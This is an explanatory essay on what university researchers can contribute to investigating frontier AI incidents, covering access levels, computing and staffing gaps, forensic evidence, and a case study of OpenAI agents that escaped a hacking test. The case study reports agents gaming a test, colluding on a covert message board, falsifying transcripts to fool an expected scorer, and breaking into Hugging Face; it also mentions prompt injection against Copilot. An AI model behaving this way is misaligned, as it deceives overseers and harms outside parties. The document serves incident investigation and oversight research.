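# What university researchers can and cannot do when a frontier AI model fails

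## What investigators must find out, and what universities have to work with

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. An AI incident is an event in which a model causes harm or seriously departs from what its developer or user intended. After an incident, investigators must find out what the model did, how often it does it, why, and what damage followed. One company owns the model, the records of what it did, and the systems used to build it.

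A government with a small technical team may count on universities for help in an AI emergency. Universities employ thousands of computer scientists, and academics developed many of the methods that an investigator would use. People dispute how much those methods can help a researcher who cannot inspect the model's internals, has no training records and has never run a system of that size. The answer varies a good deal between parts of an investigation.

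*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes AI agents that broke out of testing environments and got into outside companies. Some of these cases, including the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, led to investigations, but these were voluntary and narrow and left important questions open. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The brief recommends that lawmakers require one after any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, and those investigations would need staff.

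### How developers build and run a frontier model

A developer starts with pretraining, in which it gathers an enormous body of text and code and has a network of adjustable numbers predict each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly so that the right fragment would have scored higher. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and modify the model. Bad data can introduce a fault at this stage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists poisoned, false and unrepresentative training data among the possible causes of an incident.

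Pretraining produces a fluent text predictor, which the developer then trains to be useful. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a program or a human rater scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored higher. If raters like flattery, or the model can pass a test without solving the problem, training reinforces the flattery or the shortcut. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its chat models, that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. OpenAI offered this only as a hypothesis, even though it had all its own records.

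A model's weights produce answers only when serving software runs them. This software loads the weights onto many chips, routes each user's request to a machine, compiles the arithmetic for that hardware and picks each next fragment of text from the model's ranked candidates. An error in any of these steps can spoil the answers even if the weights are unchanged. The developer also puts a standing instruction, the system prompt, before the user's words. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

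An agent is a model that runs in a loop and takes actions with tools such as a command line or a browser. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Faults can occur in the scaffolding and tools as well as in the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. Outsiders can also plant instructions in material that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Testers used this attack to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal a user's private data with a single email.

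The same failure can have very different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded drastic shortcuts, a routing error may have sent the request to the wrong version of the model, the scaffolding may have cut off half the instructions, or a web page may have contained a hidden command. Investigators look for the root cause, which is the change or condition without which the failure would not have occurred. They often find a chain of several causes.

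### The tasks of an investigation

Six tasks follow from this, in roughly this order:

1. **Preserve and read the records.** Investigators secure the logs before anyone deletes or overwrites them. They then reconstruct events from the agent's transcript, which contains its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and the tools' outputs.
2. **Measure the failure.** They recreate the situation many times and count how often the model misbehaves, under which conditions and in which versions.
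3. **Find the cause in serving or in training.** They check whether the same weights behave properly on other software or hardware. If the fault stays with the weights, they work back through the training data and the scoring.
4. **Look inside the model.** They examine its internal activity for signs that the written reasoning leaves out, for instance that the model treated the situation as a test.
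5. **Check for an attack.** They ask whether an outsider provoked the behaviour, tampered with the model or stole something, and which systems the agent itself entered.
6. **Judge the harm.** Doctors, biologists, cryptographers or other specialists work out what the model's output did, or could have done, in the world.

In a live emergency several of these run at once, and the search for an attacker may well begin on the first day. They appear in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can recreate a situation without records of it, and investigators will struggle to find causes in training if they cannot trigger the failure reliably.

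### Three levels of access

Suppose forty people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant. An inspector with black-box access may only order dishes and send them to a laboratory for testing. With grey-box access, the inspector may also read the order slips, delivery notes and the fridge's temperature log. With white-box access, the inspector may enter the kitchen, swab the surfaces and read the recipes.

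Black-box access means the investigator sees only inputs and outputs, as any paying customer does. A grey-box investigator also sees logs, prompts and tool records, but not the weights or the training data. White-box access covers the weights, the internal activity, the training data and the training process. Measuring a failure requires at least black-box access, reconstructing an incident on someone else's system requires grey-box access, and looking inside a model requires its weights.

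Terms such as "grey-box" do not have fixed meanings, which can cause trouble in a contract. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) define grey-box access, the middle level, as a limited view of the model's internal activity or of the raw scores it assigns to candidate words. An investigator who receives those scores but no logs has little from which to reconstruct an incident, so an access agreement should list the items to be provided and not rely on the label. The paper also explains why developers restrict what evaluators see. They fear that each deeper level of access raises the risk that someone will steal the model, tamper with it or keep access after the job ends.

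### Who investigates now

Developers do much of the investigating because they hold the evidence. When an incident includes a break-in, the affected companies may also bring in security firms. Hurel and colleagues survey the small field of outside evaluators that has grown up around the developers. METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute works on auditing. Irregular, a company, focuses on cybersecurity. In government, Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

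None of these bodies is a university. They mainly evaluate models, testing them for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before or after release. That work prepares them well to measure a failure, but less well to read a week of logs from a system that has already gone wrong, so they too would be learning part of the job.

### What universities hold: chips

The gap in computing power is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large American developers had at the end of 2025. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch, a research group, models most of these figures from electricity use and spending, so they are uncertain, and OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and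 Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company.

| Holder | AI chips (approximate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1,583,000 H100-equivalents |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 H100-equivalents |
| Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer | 5,448 |
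| Typical academic AI researcher, 2024 | 4 |

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has chips of the H100's generation, so OpenAI alone had roughly 300 times its capacity. No single team gets the whole machine. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a project on the entry-level route receives up to 10,000 chip-hours to use within three months, enough to run fewer than five chips continuously. A larger route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 chip-hours over six months, or about 34 chips. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on Isambard-AI and its sister machine in Cambridge. Capacity had met demand during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that it was becoming a constraint.

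In the United States, the pilot of a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. American academics also share older national machines, but the most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer, so claims about "universities" in this debate often apply to only a few dozen of them.

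Some evidence suggests that chips matter less than this. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that papers using more computing power tended to get more citations, but it found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked in a university or a company. However, the finding covers only completed papers, so it misses projects abandoned for lack of chips. Researchers can also choose questions that fit their equipment, while an investigator has to study the model that failed.

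That model may be too big to load. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that published model sizes have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, though frontier developers have stopped reporting theirs. At one byte per weight, that many weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need thirteen of them just to hold the model, and the typical academic has four.

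### What universities hold: models

Anyone with an account can query the closed models that companies sell, and a modest number of queries is cheap. This black-box access covers only models currently on sale, and the developer may have withdrawn the version that failed or never released it.

For deeper study, academics depend on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, compared eight developers in November 2025 and reported that Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for lesser models, and the institute listed none for Anthropic. If the faulty model came from one of the leading American companies, outside researchers would probably have to study a substitute.

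University researchers have plenty of practice with open-weight models, which can substitute for closed ones. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models. Among the papers that used or adapted a model, the open-weight share fell from 95.8% in 2018–2022 to 91.8% in 2023–2025. The share of all papers that adapted a model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, while the share that used one without adapting it rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. Adapting a model is closer to what an investigator does, so this shift is unwelcome. The type of support researchers receive also seems to matter. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, perhaps because credits work only on one vendor's platform. Papers that acknowledged grants of hardware or supercomputer time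 were slightly more likely to use one.

The models in these papers also tend to be small and old. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average model that scientists adopted. Nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion weights, and in every field the typical model was at least three years old when the paper using it was published. Both studies cover science as a whole, from linguistics to materials research, so they understate what AI safety specialists do. But they give a fair idea of how few academics work with models near the frontier.

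### What universities hold: people

Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the companies are drawing away professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern AI. The figures support this better for students. According to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey, 61.4% of new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known went to industry in 2025. That share is large but has barely changed from 60.4% in 2020. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the opposite movement among AI specialists. It reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates took academic jobs. The two sources count different graduates over different years, and it would be rash to rely on the second alone.

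Few computing professors leave universities for industry. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* puts these departures at 7.5% of all faculty losses in 2025, compared with 39% for retirement and 38% for posts at other universities. However, the number of tenured and tenure-track staff fell at every rank that year, for the first time since at least 2020. These counts cover all of computing, so they would barely change if a company hired away a dozen people who understood large-scale training, even though an investigation might badly need those people.

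### Access, resources and know-how

Arguments about universities often confuse three shortages. A team has an access gap when it lacks evidence that someone else could hand over, such as logs, weights or training records. It has a resource gap when it lacks chips, money or staff time. It has a know-how gap when its members have never done this kind of work, and so cannot interpret the evidence even when they have it and the computing power to analyze it.

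A developer can close an access gap with a single decision, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it gave Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research employee-level access. A shortage of resources takes longer to fix. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that its success rate for applicants dropped from 26% to 19%. UKRI's call for the British entry-level route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offers free chip-hours but no other funding, so salaries have to be paid from elsewhere. A government could still set money and machines aside before an emergency.

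Practical know-how is harder to transfer. Engineers at the companies learn on the job what a healthy training run across thousands of chips looks like and how to tell a compiler error from a fault in the weights. Little of this is published, and apart from a few university-led training runs, academics have had nowhere to practise. The evidence for this gap is indirect. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with an industry co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to adapt a model, and the difference remained after they controlled for funding, computing support and model size. They think practical engineering knowledge is a plausible reason, but acknowledge that industry researchers may simply choose such projects. In computer science, the share of papers with an industry co-author fell from 19.2% to 9.1% after 2022, so if co-authorship does pass on this knowledge, less of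 it is now reaching universities. An older survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that talent limited their choice of projects more than computing power did.

Academics also face limits other than access, computing power and experience. OpenAI had all three when GPT-4o turned flattering, but it could only guess at the cause because it lacked a developed science of how training choices produce behaviour. How much each of the three gaps matters also depends on the task. An academic who studies the internals of open-weight models may have the skill to examine a closed one but not the permission. The same person might not know where to start with a company's serving software, even with full access to it. Medical researchers who judge whether a model's advice hurt patients need the transcripts and the patients' records, but not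 a computing cluster or experience of training models.

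## Reconstructing what happened from logs and transcripts

### What to save first

Someone has to preserve the records of an AI incident before anyone can read them. Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy evidence in order of volatility, starting with what disappears fastest, so they copy a machine's memory before its disk and the disk before the archive. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers.

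| Layer | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips during a request | The next request may overwrite it |
| 2 | The full text put before the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents | It goes when the request ends, unless the operator logs it |
| 3 | Messages and tool calls in transit | Only a recorder already running on the network can catch them |
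| 4 | Ordinary memory of the servers | Specialists can copy it, but few tools can interpret it |
| 5 | Serving logs | They survive if someone turned logging on |
| 6 | The document store that the system searches for its answers | It changes as people add and remove documents |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved notes | They survive if the scaffolding keeps them |
| 8 | Weights, including saved earlier versions | Stable, but only the holder can reach them |
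| 9 | Training data and training history | The most stable, usually held by the original developer |

Evidence from the top three layers survives only if the operator had the right recording in place beforehand, and an investigator who arrives after the event can do almost nothing to recover it. The list also shows what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call an inversion. The evidence at the bottom lasts longest and often explains the cause best, but the developer usually holds it. The firm or regulator that first notices the harm can reach the logs and traces in the middle, if those exist.

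Investigators may later have to prove that nobody altered the copy they saved. For fixed files such as weights, they compute a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, and record everyone who handles the copy. Document stores and agents' notes keep changing, so investigators take dated snapshots. A model behind a company's interface is harder to preserve because the developer may update or withdraw it without notice. An outsider who tests it a week later cannot tell whether it is still the model that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to supply a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. They call this model version attestation, and the field does not yet have it.

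Universities can do this kind of work. Digital forensics is an established academic subject, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun work at the University of Guelph in Canada and Aalborg University in Denmark. But researchers have had little practice applying forensics to AI systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their procedure as a first scaffold, which nobody has yet evaluated across a set of real investigations.

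### One incident, three levels of confidence

In one invented case, a financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to adapt the model, corrupted an entry in the document store or planted an instruction in something the agent read. A model update or a weak check on the payment tool could also be the cause.

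The developer, which has white-box access, traces the steering to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access, with prompts, documents, tool records and the logs of its own policy checks. It can show that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence account of how the failure unfolded. A regulator with black-box access has only the reported outputs, and the developer has already updated the model, so the regulator tests a substitute model. It can show with low confidence that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read.

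The grading is sensible, and a final report that marks each claim this way would be more honest than one with a single verdict. But the grading makes white-box access look more decisive than it is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications and not automatic proof. The invented case also leaves out a conflict of interest. The party that can reach high confidence also has the most to lose from the answer, so outsiders may have good reason to doubt a finding they cannot check.

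### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented real investigation is much messier. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment.

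*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Agents with impossible tasks began probing Artifactory, the internal store from which they could install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent discovered that it could leave notes for the others there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

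Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out any flag without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They spent the next several days trying to fool the scorer they expected, in joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the result would help the others.

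The attack grew out of these projects. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents left other work to join in, and about 700 took part overall. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators never established, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

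When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Three days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Two of these credentials were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the attack, a match that neither company could have made from its own records alone.

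OpenAI had the evidence for weeks before anyone understood what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

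### Three people, six days

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The three-person team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked as a contractor to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work in its offices that evening. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, and published on 26 August.

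The agreement listed seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed.

To answer these questions, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the length limit on folder names. The team reassembled them into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models as research assistants.

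The team had what this field calls grey-box access, and an unusually generous form of it, since ordinary customers do not see a model's unedited reasoning. But they could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents, which even black-box access would normally allow, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Weights are near the stable end of the order of volatility, but preserving them does not help an investigator if nobody may run them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explained that some people suspect a hacking test made the agents more inclined to hack. To find out, the team would have had to rerun the set-up with other kinds of impossible tasks, which they could not do without the model.

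### How much of the evidence was missing

An investigator who receives transcripts from a company needs to know what is missing. On the first visit, the team got about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more. It received the full message board late on the last day. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how these files related to the full set.

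On the second visit, the team found a way to estimate how much of the attack on Hugging Face was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to its transcripts. Three out of fifteen is a weak basis for an estimate (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%), and a closer search by OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced a quarter of these to the team's transcripts. Allowing for matches that the search missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack.

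OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. A search like that finds transcripts that show the break-in itself but misses those that show only the planning. For the third visit, the company used a simpler rule and pulled every ExploitGym transcript from the period that contained the message board's address. There were 1,196, some of which the team already had.

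The team repeated the check on 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. The transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity itself, a little over 90%, because many broke off early or had gaps.

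Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that before the third visit, the team knew that agents gave themselves names and sent each other orders to hold or go ahead, but could not tell whether this was real coordination or a sort of play-acting. The team found the large joint projects, and the agents that took risks for the others, only once the fuller set let them follow a project from one transcript to the next. If they had stopped after two visits, their published account would have lacked these findings, which were its most important part.

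The draft reports also seem to have helped the team get better data. At the start of August, the team had proposed a broader set of transcripts and left the choice to OpenAI, which declined it to save time. After the team stated in its second draft how small a share of the attack the transcripts covered, OpenAI confirmed the figure and invited the team back to see more. Other academics negotiating with a company could use the same approach, since a measured gap is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about access.

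### Matching messages with authors and times

Besides testing coverage, tracing helped Wijk and colleagues interpret the messages on the board, which were often strings of abbreviations that made no sense without the reasoning of the agent that wrote them. By linking messages with their writers and readers, they could say who proposed an idea, who took it up and what came of it. They had read "PHASEONE" as a stage in some collective plan, and discovered only on the third visit that it was part of the names of two agents, the board's founder and the agent that became its chief coordinator.

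The team also had to work out when each action happened. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. So the team found moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the actions evenly between them. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 200, the team placed step 150 at 14:15.

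To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where prediction was easy. As a second check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to order the events of a five-day attack, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they were only a minute apart.

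### Records that the agents had altered

The agents thought a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some made the record show one command when the computer had run another. The team found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also knows its search missed some cases, including a test by the agent that had founded the board.

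They could spot the tests largely because the agents had not falsified their written reasoning. An agent would write that it was about to try the trick, the record would then show an output that did not fit the command, and the agent would write that the trick had worked. An agent that left its plans out of its written reasoning would be far harder to catch. An investigator who suspects this needs a second record that the agent could not access, such as a log kept by the machine that hosts the agent's environment.

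The team had similar doubts about the message board. They saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, and the team had no transcripts from that day. The team thinks tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out. The records also started late because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but the team saw only one transcript from before the switch and none of the earlier messages.

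### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and a million of them is about 750,000 words. One person reading full-time at a normal pace would have needed more than thirty years to read 1,300 transcripts of just a million tokens each.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve sweeps covered the whole collection, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, helping other agents or tampering with records. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The team checked what it could of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages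 in six days.

Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The first search for deception missed the falsified records. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent that reviewed the case for the team suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh.

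Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and supplied about 5% of the agents. Cotra said the team would have struggled to notice if Sol had tried to hide the most troubling evidence, and that their method was "completely not robust to that". They saw no sign that it had lied. Wijk and colleagues write that a competent human given enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that they are less sure of this account than of their work on simpler incidents. They also say they could not have done the job in the time available without AI. These statements seem right, so future investigators will have to test how accurately their AI models read the evidence.

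Social scientists have known how to check such labels for decades, because they have the same problem with research assistants who sort interviews or newspaper articles into categories. Two people label the same sample independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree. They then compare the machine's labels with the human ones and publish the error rate. The Hugging Face investigators had no time for much of this, which left some of their figures imprecise. For example, the share of agents that showed interest in tampering was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under a loose one.

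The outside team had an AI agent label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, since one agent could have several motives. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% and the solutions or records for roughly 30%. If these labels are correct, the agents were mainly trying to avoid getting caught by an examiner. That is more worrying than trying to obtain the answers to the test, which is the natural guess and the explanation given in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). But the team did not have time to inspect the labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate. Two graduate students with a clear set of definitions could have checked all 100 cases in a few weeks if OpenAI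 had let them see the transcripts.

Investigators could also plant known examples of bad behaviour in the collection and count how many the AI reader finds. They could have a model from a different developer reread a sample. A company may refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it can run an open-weight model, the kind academics know best, on its own premises.

### The terms, and what people made of them

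OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence the team saw came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had built during training in May. They also excluded 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's own research systems. The team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI's other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for the company and its lawyers.

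OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The two sides agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms in general, and could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't disclose. The team stated that it had not. The team's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public version, so the rest were paraphrased or left out. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response.

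Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two accounts came out that day, a 91-page one from the outsiders and a 37-page one from OpenAI. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's word for everything outside the agreed dates.

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting anyone, and call the three investigators among the most respected people in their field. They object that a company with money and reputation at stake chose who would investigate and what they could see. Greenblatt himself, only half joking, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in outsiders or share data.

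Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting extra data during a very busy period. The team took no fee apart from the free credits. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these pressures affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating the cuts, though they stand by their conclusions.

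The criticisms and the praise are more compatible than they first appear. The work was careful, and outsiders can assess it largely because the team was open about its weaknesses. But the contract allowed the team to answer only what the agents did in one week. A university team would have faced the same limits because they came from the contract. Professors with secure posts might feel less need to stay on good terms with the company, although they too would want it to invite them back.

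### Which steps a university team could have done

Much of this work calls for skills that any large university has. The rarer ones come at the bottom of the table.

| Step | Main skill | In universities | What OpenAI had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and securing records | Digital forensics | Common in specialist groups | Permission, before the records changed |
| Estimating how much was missing | Random sampling | Very common | The whole message board and a wider set of transcripts |
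| Rebuilding times | Data cleaning and statistics | Very common | True times for a few actions, as a check |
| Labelling messages and motives | Coding of qualitative data, classifier validation | Very common | The agents' unedited reasoning |
| Interviewing staff | Interviewing | Very common | Nine researchers' time |
| Following agents through long transcripts | Experience of working with agents | Uncommon | High usage limits and a model without hacking filters |
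| Understanding how the systems produced the records | Knowledge of the company's infrastructure | Rare | Engineers willing to explain it |

Reading agents' transcripts takes skill. The writing is terse and full of private abbreviations, and a single remark may depend on something that happened a million words earlier. A newcomer can easily mistake a boast for an achievement, or a plan for an action. Even a professional team misread the name of the most important agent on two of its three visits. Academics can practise, since anyone with an open-weight model and some patience can set up agents and read what they do, but few will have practised on anything of this size.

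The work also needs special treatment from the company. The filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping hackers at first hindered the analysis, because the evidence was full of hacking. OpenAI supplied a version without the filters, which the team describes as crucial, and raised the team's usage limit in two steps from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A professor with an ordinary paid account would have neither, and $400,000 would be a very large sum for a group with no budget to rent extra chips.

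Knowledge of the infrastructure is the hardest thing for outside researchers to supply. An environment reset erased part of an agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. One agent wrote that it had found messages from itself that it could not remember sending. A reader who did not know about resets might think that another agent had forged the messages or that the agent was confused. The team needed OpenAI's engineers to explain how the company had assembled each set of records, and they could not retrieve anything from its systems themselves. After leaving the building, they could not check details in the transcripts, as they acknowledge in several footnotes. General training in statistics or forensics would not have filled these gaps. A university team would have needed the same help, and probably more.

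## Measuring the failure and finding faults in the serving software

Once investigators have read the records, they need to know how often the model fails and whether the fault lies in its weights or in the software that runs them. In April 2024, customers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. But in the summer of 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's responses worse at the same time.

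### Three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each kind needs its own software. Anthropic aimed to give customers equally good answers on all three, but some customers reported that month that they weren't getting them. In a postmortem published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate bugs.

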